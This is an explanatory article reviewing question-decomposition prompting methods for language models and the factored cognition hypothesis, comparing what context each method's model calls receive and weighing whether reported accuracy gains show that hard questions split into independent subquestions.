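# What Decomposed Prompting Shows About Whether Reasoning Splits into Independent Subquestions

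## The claim that hard questions split into smaller ones

In question decomposition, a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, breaks a hard question into smaller ones, answers those, and builds the final answer from the results. Researchers have published several versions since 2022, including least-to-most prompting, successive prompting, decomposed prompting and factored question decomposition. All four are alternatives to a simpler technique, in which the model reasons to the answer in one continuous text. When decomposition gets better results, it looks like evidence that hard problems split into parts that separate solvers could handle. The strength of that evidence depends on what "split" means and on what else changed in the experiment.

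### Prompts, calls and chains of thought

People steer a language model with a prompt, the text that comes before the model's output. A prompt often contains a few worked examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the pattern without further training. One round of prompt and output is a call. The text in the prompt is the call's context, and the model can use only that text and what it learned in training. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a person or a controlling program copies it into the new prompt.

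Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared two styles of worked example. In both, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. One example gave only the total, 11, while the other first explained that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is 11. The new question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys six more. After the answer-only example, the model answered 27. After the example with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

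This step-by-step writing is called a chain of thought (CoT), and it is "monolithic" when the model does all of it in one call. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, CoT more than doubled the scores of the largest models that Wei and colleagues tested but didn't help small ones.

A chain of thought already breaks a problem into steps, so comparing it with a decomposition method means comparing two ways of splitting, which can differ only slightly. In a worked example from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The chain-of-thought version gives Anna's total as seven and the combined total as 12. The least-to-most version contains the same two sums but first lists the questions of how many apples Anna has and how many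 they have together. Zhou and colleagues produced the chain-of-thought prompt by deleting that list.

The listed items are subquestions, their answers are subanswers, and recomposition is the step that turns the subanswers into a final answer. In the Elsa example, one call does all of this. Other methods, and least-to-most prompting on other tasks, send the subquestions to separate calls. The claim becomes interesting in those cases, because a separate call may lack something the rest of the reasoning would have supplied.

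### The factored cognition hypothesis

Outside prompting research, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out the claim in a series of talks in spring 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the idea as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, credit Stuhlmüller with the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that tasks can be broken up this way. Stuhlmüller put it as a question: "How decomposable is cognitive work?"

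Ought's page introduces the idea with a thought experiment about which questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You couldn't answer one about an unfamiliar corner of physics, because 15 minutes is too short to learn the field. You could clearly do more if you could delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also had 15 minutes of subjective time. If every copy had 100 assistants of its own, there would be 10,000 helpers at the second level, and you could keep adding levels in the same way. Nobody in this tree ever works for longer than 15 minutes or knows the big picture. The question is what, if anything, the tree still couldn't answer.

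In the talk, real people take the place of the copies. Each person works in a "workspace" that holds one question, and can send subquestions to other people, who get workspaces of their own. Workspaces share nothing except these questions and their answers. Large objects, such as a whole book, are passed as pointers, references that a person can open when needed. The short time limit and the isolation are meant to stop anyone from building up an understanding that isn't in the written record. Some of the prompting methods do something close to this, with a model call in place of each person.

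Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, care whether hard questions split into smaller ones because a person who cannot check a long and difficult argument may still be able to check each small step. They also hope to build strong answers out of many weak ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a scheme called amplification, in which a person splits a question, several copies of a weaker AI system answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined result.

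### Three claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis combines the claims that a good split of the question exists, that the model can find it, and that the parts can be solved separately and their answers recombined. Any one of these claims can be false for a given question while the other two are true.

In one sense, it is trivially true that some split exists. Stuhlmüller points out that a tree of workspaces can run any algorithm, since one could use it to build an interpreter for a programming language. For example, it can multiply two large numbers by multiplying smaller ones and adding the results. But a question may split into many pieces, and finding them may be no easier than answering it. Stuhlmüller's example is judging whether one sentence contradicts another, which a person who reads the language can do immediately. To do this without relying on that ability, the tree might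 have to compute each sentence's meaning from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases. He concedes that this is computationally intractable, and that getting the decomposition right is "substantially harder" than the original task.

Ought could accept an exponential amount of computation because it planned to train a fast model to imitate the tree's answers, without ever running the whole tree. A prompting method has to run every call, so a good split must meet a stricter standard. The model must answer the parts more reliably than it answers the whole question, and there must be few enough parts to run in practice. Christiano and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about decomposition, warn that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

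A good split may also exist without the model ever proposing it. Christiano and colleagues did not test this possibility. They trained systems on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm did all the splitting. They say their experiments give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

Zhou and colleagues remark that once we know how to break a mathematics problem into subproblems we can solve, we have essentially solved it. If that is right, decomposition only moves the difficulty into the step that writes the subquestions, and that step may not split. Stuhlmüller proposes splitting it too, though in 2018 this had not been shown to work. One subquestion is what approach to take, and another is what result that approach gives. The first can receive as much effort as it needs, including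 further subquestions about how best to look for approaches.

The talk's hardest case for solving parts separately is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters brings concepts and rules of thumb that nobody wrote down. Strangers working for 15 minutes each would have to replace that knowledge with explicit notes, and Stuhlmüller admits that it is not entirely clear to him how. The solution may well have distinct lines, and somebody may know what they are, but each line may make sense only to someone who has absorbed the others.

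The analogy is imperfect for language models. Every call to a model draws on the same training, so a new call starts with general knowledge of mathematics but lacks knowledge of this particular problem and of what earlier calls worked out about it. Combining the subanswers can also produce a wrong answer, even when every subanswer is right.

### Parallel, chained and self-contained subquestions

"Mostly independent" can mean that most subquestions can be answered without the answers to the others, or that someone who has never seen the original question could answer most of them. These two properties have little to do with each other.

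Radhakrishnan and colleagues give the example "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" It splits into two subquestions: when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004). The subquestions are parallel, meaning they can be answered in any order or at the same time, because neither needs the other's answer. Each is also self-contained, meaning a person or a model call can answer it correctly without seeing the original question. Recomposition only requires comparing the two years. The disagreement over decomposition is mostly about hard questions that don't split this cleanly.

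*Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about a report of an American football game, "Who kicked the longest field goal in the first half?" The first subquestion asks for all the field goals of the first half, and the answer is 12, 42 and 33 yards. The next asks for the largest of these, which is 42. The last asks who kicked the 42-yard field goal, and the answer is Matt Bryant. These subquestions are chained, because nobody could write the last one before knowing the number 42. Zhou and colleagues say that the subquestions in least-to-most prompting are usually dependent in this way, and contrast them with earlier work that split questions into independent ones.

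A chained subquestion can still be self-contained once it includes the earlier answer it depends on. Asking for the largest of 12, 42 and 33 requires no knowledge of football, the game or the original question. Conversely, a subquestion that needs no earlier answer may still need the text of the problem, as does "How many apples does Anna have?", the first question in its chain.

The last step of the football example is a borderline case. In successive prompting, the model call that answers a subquestion includes the game report but not the original question. The subquestion "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?" no longer mentions the first half. This doesn't affect the answer in this game, but if another player had kicked a 42-yard field goal after half-time, the subquestion would have had two correct answers, and choosing between them would have required the original question. So a subquestion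 can lose a condition even when every earlier subanswer is correct and copied in accurately. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed a related fault in their own method, in which the model sometimes failed to phrase a subquestion so that it could be answered without additional context.

The strongest version of the hypothesis is that hard questions split into self-contained subquestions that can be answered in parallel. A weaker version allows a subquestion to depend on earlier answers, as long as it is self-contained once those answers are filled in. Under the weaker version, separate solvers can still handle the subquestions and each step can still be checked, but the solvers have to work in sequence.

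### Why higher accuracy does not settle any of the three

A decomposed method can beat a monolithic chain of thought on a benchmark even if the benchmark's questions don't decompose. Decomposed prompts tend to differ from monolithic ones in other ways too, and some of those differences raise scores by themselves.

The clearest case comes from Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*. Chain-of-thought evaluations often find the model's answer by searching for the number after the words "answer is", but models do not always finish with those words. One chain ended by stating that Parker will need eight packs of gum to last him 30 days, which answers the question but would be missed by the search. Khot and colleagues added a second call that only read the finished reasoning and extracted the answer. Accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on MultiArith,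 another set of arithmetic problems. These large gains came without splitting any of the mathematics problems, since the reasoning was still one chain of thought.

Tools are another confound. Dua and colleagues tested successive prompting on DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs that often call for counting, sorting or subtraction. In their best setting, chain of thought scored 27.6 on F1, a measure of the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and successive prompting scored 31.9. The successive prompting system used a calculator for subquestions it could parse as arithmetic. When the language model did the arithmetic instead, the score fell to 29.9, so the calculator accounted for 2.0 points of the 4.3-point advantage. Splitting the questions made the calculator usable, which is a practical benefit, but the calculator's share of the gain is not evidence that a model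 reasons better in parts.

The remaining 2.3 points also have a rival explanation. Successive prompting looks up new worked examples similar to each step, whereas chain of thought gets a single set similar to the whole question. Khot and colleagues' method had a similar advantage on CommaQA, a set of questions about invented people and films. They shrank the dataset so that at least four examples would fit in a chain-of-thought prompt, while each of their subtask prompts held eight. They attribute part of the benefit of a finer split to the additional examples.

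Extra examples do not fully explain the gap between decomposed prompting and chain of thought. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a task of joining the last letters of a list of words, and found that giving chain of thought eight examples instead of two closed only a small part of the gap. This is good evidence for that task, but not for benchmarks where nobody ran the check.

Extra computation could also explain some of the gains from decomposing, because more calls and subquestions produce more text, and a model does some computation for every piece of text it writes. Wei and colleagues tested whether the amount alone matters by having models write a row of dots, as long as the equation for the problem, before answering. The models did about as well as they did with no reasoning at all. This is evidence against length alone as an explanation for chain of thought, at least in the models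 of 2022, but a decomposed method adds written reasoning rather than dots. A fairer comparison is a rolled-out control, a single chain of thought that spells out the same steps as the decomposed method. Khot and colleagues ran such controls on their artificial tasks, but the decomposed version still had separate prompts with their own examples. When it did better on a letter-joining task, Khot and colleagues concluded that separate prompts are better at *teaching* hard subtasks, which is a narrower conclusion than that the task divides.

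Even a gain that passes all these checks may be weak evidence that hard questions split into smaller ones. In many experiments, the researchers wrote the split into the prompt. Dua and colleagues annotated 300 DROP questions with decompositions by hand, and the decomposition prompts of Khot and colleagues specify which subtasks to run and in what order. Success then shows only that the model can apply a split that people found. In other experiments, the later calls still contain the earlier subquestions and subanswers, so a high score cannot show that the model could have solved the parts separately.

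## How the methods divide a question and what each call sees

Whether an experiment tests independence depends on what text each call contains. That text varies a lot between methods, and for some methods it also varies between benchmarks.

In a monolithic chain of thought, the model answers the field-goal question ("Who kicked the longest field goal in the first half?") from a prompt containing worked examples, the game report and the question. It lists the field goals, picks the longest and names the kicker, and everything it writes stays in its context until the end. A decomposition method has to specify which call writes the subquestions, which answers them and which gives the final answer.

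### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou and colleagues have the model plan first and solve afterwards. The planning prompt contains fixed examples of how to split a question, followed by the new question, and the model responds with a list of subquestions. Zhou and colleagues add the original question to the end of this list, then give the model one item at a time. Each solving prompt contains fixed examples of solved subquestions, then the subquestions answered so far with their answers, then the next item. The answer to the last item is the final answer.

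Joining the last letters of words shows how strongly one step can depend on the one before. Given the list "think, machine, learning", the planning call writes out the sublists "think", "think, machine" and the full list. The solving prompt has two examples. The first derives "ke" from "think, machine" from scratch, and the second starts from "ke" and adds the "g" of "learning" to get "keg". Zhou and colleagues call these a base case and a recursive step. The chain-of-thought prompt they compare it with uses the same two lists, but collects all three letters again for the longer one.

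Most of the subquestions are chained, but some are parallel. SCAN is a benchmark in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. One of the planning examples splits "look opposite right thrice after walk" into "look opposite right", "look opposite right thrice" and "walk". The second command builds on the first, but "walk" doesn't depend on either. In one of the examples for DROP, a benchmark of questions about paragraphs, the question is how many Pakistanis and Indonesians live in Bahrain, and the model could look up the two numbers in either order. The procedure handles parallel subquestions like chained ones, in sequence and with the earlier answers in the prompt, so we can't tell from a correct answer whether the model needed the earlier ones.

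Another DROP example resembles the field-goal question. The question there is how long Dan Carpenter's longest field goal was, and the plan has only one subquestion, about all of his field goals. If the model followed that pattern for our question, the one subquestion would be about all the field goals of the first half, and the answer would be 12, 42 and 33 yards. The last call would then answer the original question with this list in its context, so it would have to both find the largest number and name the kicker. The planning call couldn't list the finer chain of subquestions in advance, since the last of them contains the number 42.

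In the DROP prompts, every solving call contains the passage, but only the last one contains the original question, so the model answers the earlier subquestions without being told what they are for. In the versions for the GSM8K word problems, the model can see what the subquestions are for. In the one-shot version, whose only example is the Elsa problem, the model lists and solves the subquestions in one call. A second call contains all of that text plus "The answer is:", and the model fills in the result.

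Zhou and colleagues also wrote a more elaborate GSM8K version with separate planning and solving prompts, which contain seven and four examples respectively. Even in this version, the solving examples put the whole problem above every subquestion, so the prompt for working out how old Mohamed was four years ago also includes the final question about Kody's age. This may be hard to avoid with word problems, which often put a fact and the question in the same sentence. For example, someone would have to rewrite "If Mohamed is currently twice 30 years old, how old is Kody?" to hide the question while keeping the fact.

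### Successive prompting

Dua and colleagues alternate between asking and answering. The model writes one simple question, a separate call answers it, and only then does the model write the next one. Their equations show exactly what goes into each call. Let p be the passage, q the original question, q₁, q₂ and so on the simple questions, a₁, a₂ and so on their answers, and y the final answer. L stands for a call to the language model, and the arrow points to its output. Leaving out the worked examples that every prompt also contains, the procedure is:

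```
q₁ ← L(p, q)
a₁ ← L(p, q₁)
q₂ ← L(p, q, q₁, a₁)
a₂ ← L(p, q₂)
...
y  ← L(p, q, q₁, a₁, ..., qₛ, aₛ)
```

In the same notation, a chain of thought is a single line, in which L(p, q) produces the reasoning and the answer together.

Each call that writes a question contains everything so far, while each call that answers one contains only the passage and that one simple question. The answering call gets earlier subanswers, such as the list of 12, 42 and 33 yards, only if the call that wrote the question copied them into it.

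The example takes seven steps. In the first six, the model writes three simple questions and answers them. In the seventh, it writes that there are no questions left and gives Matt Bryant as the final answer. Dua and colleagues treat this last step as a special case of writing a question, so the call that produces the final answer has the report, the original question and all the subanswers in its context.

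The final call doesn't have to repeat the last subanswer. One of the paper's examples asks in which two quarters Stephen Gostkowski kicked only one field goal. The last subanswer lists field goals of 38, 24 and 21 yards, and the model then gives "38 and 24" as its final answer. This is wrong, since the question asked for quarters, but it shows that the final call can select from the subanswers or depart from them. In other cases, this could let it correct a wrong subanswer.

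Asking one question at a time lets the plan depend on what the model has found so far, which is the main difference from least-to-most prompting. The model can ask "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?" after an earlier step has found the distance. But isolating the answering calls can force the model to redo work. In one artificial example that Dua and colleagues generated from Wikipedia tables, the question is which venue had the most opponents. The model finds that venue A had three opponents and venue H had two, and that three is larger. The last simple question is "Which venue has 3 opponents?" An earlier step already established that the answer is A, but the answering call doesn't include that step, so the model has to count again from the passage.

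Steps sent to the calculator are always self-contained, because it receives only an operation and its values, such as a list of items to count. In steps that require reading, however, the model has to interpret the simple question without knowing why it was asked.

### Decomposed prompting

Khot and colleagues describe their method in terms of software. A model call that they name the decomposer writes a program, which has the form

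```
P = ((f₁, Q₁, A₁), ..., (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ))
```

In each triple, Q is a sub-query, f is the function that should handle it, and A is the answer. The last answer, Aₖ, answers the original question. Each function has a handler, which may be a model call with its own worked examples, a search engine, a calculator or another program that splits its query in the same way. A controller, which is ordinary code, sends each sub-query to the right handler and adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt. As in successive prompting, the decomposer sees the earlier answers before it writes the next sub-query and its function.

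The introductory example in Decomposed Prompting is to take the first letter of every word in "Jack Ryan" and join the letters with a space. The decomposer sends "What are the words in 'Jack Ryan'?" to a function that splits text, which returns a list of the two words. The decomposer then writes a question about the first letter of #1, where #1 stands for the first answer, and marks it "foreach" so that the controller creates a separate question for each word. A second function finds the letters J and R, and a third joins them into "J R". The decomposer then ends the program, and the controller returns the last answer.

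The two letter questions are parallel and self-contained. The handler that finds the first letter of "Jack" isn't given "Ryan" or told that the letters will be joined. With foreach, ordinary code creates the question for each word. Khot and colleagues also tried having the decomposer write these questions itself. They note that this copes better when the split returns a badly formatted list, but that the model may skip a word, repeat one or change the order.

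A handler can split its own task into smaller ones, which Khot and colleagues call hierarchical decomposition. They found that the model they used had trouble picking out the letter at a given position in a word, so they made the letter-finding handler a small program. One call writes out the letters with their positions, so that "Augusta" becomes A at 1, u at 2 and so on, and another reads off the item at the requested position. The first call uses the same text-splitting handler as the main program. The top-level decomposer needs no changes because it receives only a letter.

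In recursive decomposition, the program sends smaller versions of the problem to itself. To reverse the list "newspaper, glasses, laptop, bottle", it cuts the list in half and submits each half as a new reversal problem, without including the other half. The results are "glasses, newspaper" and "bottle, laptop", which the program joins with the second half first. It reverses lists of three items or fewer with an ordinary chain of thought.

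The total number of model calls in this scheme grows roughly in proportion to the list's length, because both halves of each split list need reversing. An eight-item list takes seven runs of the reversal program and a 16-item list takes 15. Khot and colleagues say that the number of calls grows with the logarithm of the length, but that is true only of the number of levels. Of the five methods, this is the only one that can split a subquestion into further subquestions, as in Ought's tree of workspaces.

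For questions about a text, it also matters which calls contain the text. In successive prompting, both the asking and the answering calls contain the passage, so the model could work out the answer while decomposing the question and then write subquestions that lead to it. Khot and colleagues rule this out on CommaQA, their set of questions about invented people and films, by giving the decomposer the original question without the passage and the handlers the passage without the original question. For "What awards have movies produced by people born in 1910 won?", the decomposer can write the subquestions from the wording alone: who was born in 1910, then which films each of those people produced, then which awards each film won. It gets facts from the passage only through the handlers' answers.

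The same procedure could handle the field-goal question. The decomposer would have a reading handler list all the field goals in the first half, send the list to a handler that picks the largest value, and then send the reading handler the sub-query "Who kicked the #2 field goal?" The controller would only replace #2 with "42-yard", so the last sub-query would lack "in the first half", as it does in successive prompting.

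The version for open-domain questions, where the model first has to find the relevant documents, returns to the original question at the end. Khot and colleagues use the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", which is about a roller coaster. The decomposer first asks which company made it. The handler searches Wikipedia, reads the documents it finds, and returns them with an answer, Mack Rides. The decomposer then asks which country Mack Rides is from, and the handler returns Germany with more documents.

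The program could stop there, but it makes a final call that answers the full original question from the collected documents. In the example prompt, this call doesn't include the subanswers "Mack Rides" and "Germany", so they affect the result only by guiding the search. If this version beats a single search with the whole question, splitting the question may have found better documents, and the model may still have reasoned about the question as a whole.

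### CoT decomposition and factored decomposition

Radhakrishnan and colleagues use two methods that each produce a list of subquestions and subanswers. The methods differ in whether separate calls answer the subquestions. In CoT decomposition, the model works in a single call, answering each subquestion before writing the next, until it signals that it has finished. It then receives a further prompt to choose the most likely answer choice given all the preceding text.

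With CoT decomposition, the model would probably write the same three subquestions about the field goal as in successive prompting. But when it answered "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?", it would still have the original question in its context, including the words "in the first half", so it could answer correctly even if the subquestion was badly phrased. CoT decomposition also differs slightly from the one-shot GSM8K version of least-to-most prompting, in which the model writes all the subquestions before answering any of them.

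Factored decomposition also starts with a list, but the model edits it as it goes. The initial prompt contains the question and its answer choices, and the model writes a first set of subquestions. Some may refer to the answers to others. Each subquestion without such a reference goes into its own call, along with general instructions and worked examples. The model then receives the answers as a list and writes a new version of the unanswered subquestions. It can copy a subquestion unchanged, delete it, or replace a reference in it with the answer received. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has enough information.

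The two subquestions about The Shins and Paramore are parallel, so they need only one round. The initial list for the field-goal question would contain requests for the first-half field goals, the largest of them, and the player who kicked it. Only the first request could go out in the first round. Each answer would complete the next subquestion, so the loop would need three rounds. The number of rounds therefore shows how far the subquestions in the model's own split depend on earlier answers, which the fixed sequence of least-to-most prompting doesn't show.

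A more serious problem with running this example is that the answering call used by Radhakrishnan and colleagues has no place for a game report. Their questions are multiple-choice and come without a passage, so the model answers from what it learned in training. To use the report, the model would have to copy the relevant part into each subquestion. Otherwise it would have to name the game and rely on what it learned about it in training. Someone could add the report to every answering call, but the procedure would then come close to successive prompting, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe as "a less flexible version of factored decomposition". Factored decomposition is more flexible because several subquestions can be open at once and the model can revise or drop them. But the model doesn't reliably reword a subquestion that can't be answered, and sometimes asks it again and still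 gets no answer.

When the loop ends, the recomposition call receives the original question, the answer choices and all the subquestions with their subanswers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still ignore the subanswers at this stage. A correct final answer is therefore only limited evidence that the subanswers led to it, because the model may have known the answer without them. The researchers isolate the calls that answer subquestions mainly to stop misleading hints in the original question from influencing the subanswers, and this works only if the subquestions don't repeat the hints.

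### What each design can test

A subquestion can also contain the whole original question. Dua and colleagues found that when their model split a question badly, it had usually just repeated the original as its first simple question. The answering call then included the original question, even though the method was designed to leave it out. The table below describes what each procedure is designed to put into an answering call, but calls in a particular run can be less isolated.

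None of these methods requires subquestions to be parallel. When an answering call contains earlier subanswers only if they were copied into its subquestion, success supports the weaker version of the hypothesis, which allows chained subquestions. Testing the stronger version would require using only questions where no subquestion needed an earlier subanswer copied into it.

| Method and version | Original question in the answering call? | Earlier subanswers? | Source text? | Kind of independence it can test |
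|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most: letter lists, SCAN, DROP | Only in the last call | All of them | Yes on DROP; the other tasks have none | Whether the earlier subquestions can do without the original question, but not without each other's answers |
| Least-to-most: GSM8K, both versions | Yes | All of them | Yes, as part of the problem | None |
| Successive prompting | No | Only if copied into the subquestion | Yes | Whether subquestions are self-contained, given the passage |
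| Decomposed prompting: letters and list reversal | No | Only if copied into the sub-query | No, only the piece to work on | Whether subquestions are self-contained |
| Decomposed prompting: CommaQA | No | Only if copied into the sub-query | Yes | Whether subquestions are self-contained, given the passage, when the decomposer hasn't read it |
| Decomposed prompting: open-domain questions | Only in the last call | Only if copied into the sub-query; the last call gets documents instead | Yes, the retrieved documents | Whether separate subquestions find better documents |
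| CoT decomposition | Yes | All of them | Yes, if the question includes one | None |
| Factored decomposition | No | Only if copied into the subquestion | No | Whether subquestions are self-contained with no shared text at all |

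## Experiments on artificial tasks with a known decomposition

Researchers got the largest gains from decomposition on artificial tasks, where they already knew a correct way to divide the work. For example, joining the last letters of 12 words means finding each letter and adding it to a string. Such tasks also make it easy to test length generalization (solving problems with more steps than any example in the prompt), because a longer list needs more steps of the same kind. Most of the results come from GPT-3 models of 2022 or earlier, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but they are still useful for working out why dividing a task helped.

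### Joining the last letters of words

Zhou and colleagues drew common English words at random and made 500 lists for each of five lengths, from four words to 12. They ran them on code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Prompt | 4 words | 6 words | 8 words | 10 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
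| Chain of thought, two examples | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Chain of thought, eight examples | 91.0 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Least-to-most, two examples | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Least-to-most, four examples | 96.0 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |

On four-word lists, nearly all of the improvement came from writing out steps, which took the model from 0% to 84.2%. Separate calls mattered more as the lists grew. At 12 words, least-to-most prompting was 42 points ahead of chain-of-thought prompting that used the same lists as examples. The eight-example chain-of-thought prompt was 36 points behind, even though it was more than four times as long.

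The separate calls may not account for all of the improvement, because least-to-most prompting also adds one letter at a time, while the chain of thought joins them all at the end. Zhou and colleagues print five failed chains of thought, one for each length, and in all five the model found every letter correctly but joined them incorrectly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it found n, e, s and n, then wrote "ness". A single chain of thought could also build the string one letter at a time, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test one that did.

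The older model code-davinci-001 gained much less from the split, since dividing a task doesn't help much if the model usually fails at the pieces. With four examples, it scored 13.0% with chain of thought and 19.6% with least-to-most prompting on four-word lists, and both scores were at or near zero on 12-word lists.

### How small errors add up

The widening gap in the table may look like a sign that long lists need decomposition in a way that short ones don't. But a small difference in reliability per step also produces a gap that widens with length. Suppose a list of n words takes n − 1 joins, each join succeeds with the same probability p, the joins are independent of each other, and the model never repairs a mistake. Fitting p to the two-example results at four words gives a prediction for 12:

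```
accuracy(n) = p^(n − 1)

least-to-most:     p³ = 0.940   →   p ≈ 0.980   →   p¹¹ ≈ 0.80
chain of thought:  p³ = 0.842   →   p ≈ 0.944   →   p¹¹ ≈ 0.53
```

A difference of less than four percentage points in the error rate per join is therefore enough to turn a 10-point gap at four words into a gap of about 26 points at 12. The actual gap at 12 words was larger, at 42.2 points. Least-to-most prompting scored 74.0%, compared with a predicted score of about 80%, and chain of thought scored 31.8%, compared with about 53%. To match these scores, the average error per join would have to rise from 2.0% to 2.7% for least-to-most prompting and from 5.6% to 9.9% for chain of thought.

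With 500 lists per length, the least-to-most shortfall is small enough that it could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the four-example version, where the same calculation predicts 86% and the model scored 76.6%. The chain-of-thought shortfall is far too large to be chance. Differences in difficulty between lists can't explain it either, because the hard lists would mostly fail early, the easy ones would survive, and accuracy would fall more slowly than predicted. Most likely, each step gets less reliable as the list gets longer, and this happens much faster in a single chain of thought.

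The calculation is crude because it counts joins, which fits least-to-most prompting, but a chain of thought contains one long join that gets harder with more letters. Counting one step per word instead would raise the predictions to 83% and 60% and enlarge both shortfalls. Some failures are also unrelated to list length. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 random least-to-most failures on four-word lists. In seven, the model followed the wrong one of its two example patterns when joining the first two letters, a step that happens once per list regardless of length. At 12 words, this error occurred in only one failure in 20.

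Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

With the fitted values of p, the success rate falls to one half at about 12 joins for chain of thought and 34 for least-to-most prompting. A slightly more reliable step therefore nearly triples the length the model can handle. However, the measured success rate for chain of thought was 50.2% at eight words, or seven joins.

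Sinha and colleagues then show that the error rate is not constant on a task they designed. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without written reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, kept the running total correct through turn 15 in fewer than half of its runs.

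To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When the record contained only correct answers, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Adding mistakes to the record lowered accuracy further, and more mistakes lowered it more, an effect they call self-conditioning. Self-conditioning can't explain the shortfall in the letter task, because one mistake already makes the answer wrong and further mistakes don't change the score. The loss of accuracy after a long but correct record is a better candidate, as is the growing string that the model has to copy.

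### Translating longer commands

The biggest gap is on SCAN, the benchmark of commands such as "look thrice after jump". In its length split, the test commands need longer action sequences than the training commands. Zhou and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 eight examples of splitting a command and 14 of translating one. With no further training, it translated 99.7% of the test commands correctly. Its accuracy was 16.2% with chain of thought and 16.7% with examples that contained no reasoning.

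The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 translations but none of the eight splits. Its examples were short commands such as "run and look twice", so it didn't show how to break up a long one. Least-to-most prompting added both a plan and separate calls, and no version put the plan into a single call. The 83.5-point gap is therefore the combined effect of the plan and the separate calls.

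In both methods, the model wrote "look twice" as "LOOK" * 2, and an ordinary program then expanded this into the full sequence. This spared the model from writing out long repetitive answers, which is part of what makes the length split hard. The help probably didn't decide the result, because Zhou and colleagues found that the model could do the expansion itself with 99.7% accuracy when given examples.

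Least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 commands. In seven of them, the model confused "after" with "and". For "run opposite left thrice after run around left twice", it translated both halves correctly but put them in the wrong order. Such failures of recomposition, where every subanswer is right, were very rare here.

### The same steps in one chain of thought

Khot and colleagues' rolled-out controls address the problem that the SCAN comparison leaves open. The controls put the decomposed method's steps into a single chain of thought, so any remaining difference must come from something other than the procedure.

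Their first task is to pick out letters from the words of a name and join them, as in the "Jack Ryan" example. The examples in the prompts all used three-word names and asked for the first, fourth or last letter. The test asked for the third letter and included names of four and five words. An ordinary chain of thought states each letter directly, while the rolled-out version first writes out every word with numbered letters, as the decomposed method does. Khot and colleagues also rolled out least-to-most prompting the same way. Decomposed prompting stayed close to 100% accuracy as the names got longer, while all of these alternatives became noticeably less accurate.

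Khot and colleagues concluded that separate prompts teach the hard step better. If they do, the published prompts make it doubtful that having more examples is the only reason. The rolled-out chain of thought shows the model nine times how to read a letter off a numbered list, once for each word in three names. The handler for the same step has only six examples, and some of those are about words instead of letters. But the handler's input is much simpler, because each call contains one list and one question. In the rolled-out version, the list the model needs is surrounded by all the others.

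The mistakes fit this explanation. In one rolled-out chain, the model correctly numbered the letters of "Sheila", with e as the third and i as the fourth, and then gave "i" as the third letter. Decomposed prompting produced similar mistakes, such as giving "c" as the third letter of "Nancy", but less often. Isolating this unreliable step seems to have made it more reliable, and the earlier calculation shows how much that improves accuracy over several steps.

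The second task, reversing a list, is weaker evidence. The examples had three to five items and the tests had up to 10. The chain of thought didn't generalize to longer lists, and repeatedly halving the list did much better. The rolled-out control failed too, but Khot and colleagues say that its prompt became "too long and convoluted". If so, the control mostly shows that this procedure is awkward to write as a single prompt. They also tried removing the first item, reversing the rest and putting the item back at the end. This was more accurate on long lists than halving but needed more calls.

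Khot and colleagues ran list reversal on an older model, davinci-001, because its successor, davinci-002, could already do the task. Decomposition brought the older model's performance close to the newer one's. The task was the same for both, so a gain from splitting it is at least as much evidence about the model as about the task.

The third task was CommaQA-E, the questions about invented people and films. Neither the decomposer nor the answering calls were given the whole problem, so this task better tests whether subquestions are self-contained. Decomposed prompting beat chain of thought whether one handler answered all the subquestions or three handlers each answered one type. On questions that combined familiar relations in new ways, chain of thought got worse while decomposed prompting got slightly better. Khot and colleagues attribute the improvement to easier relations in that part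 of the test.

There was no rolled-out control for CommaQA-E, and the handlers had more examples than the chain of thought, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The result still shows that the calls could answer isolated subquestions well enough to beat a model that had all the information at once. Most of the remaining mistakes were in individual answers. In one case, a call listed only two of the three films that a person had written, so the final answer was missing an award.

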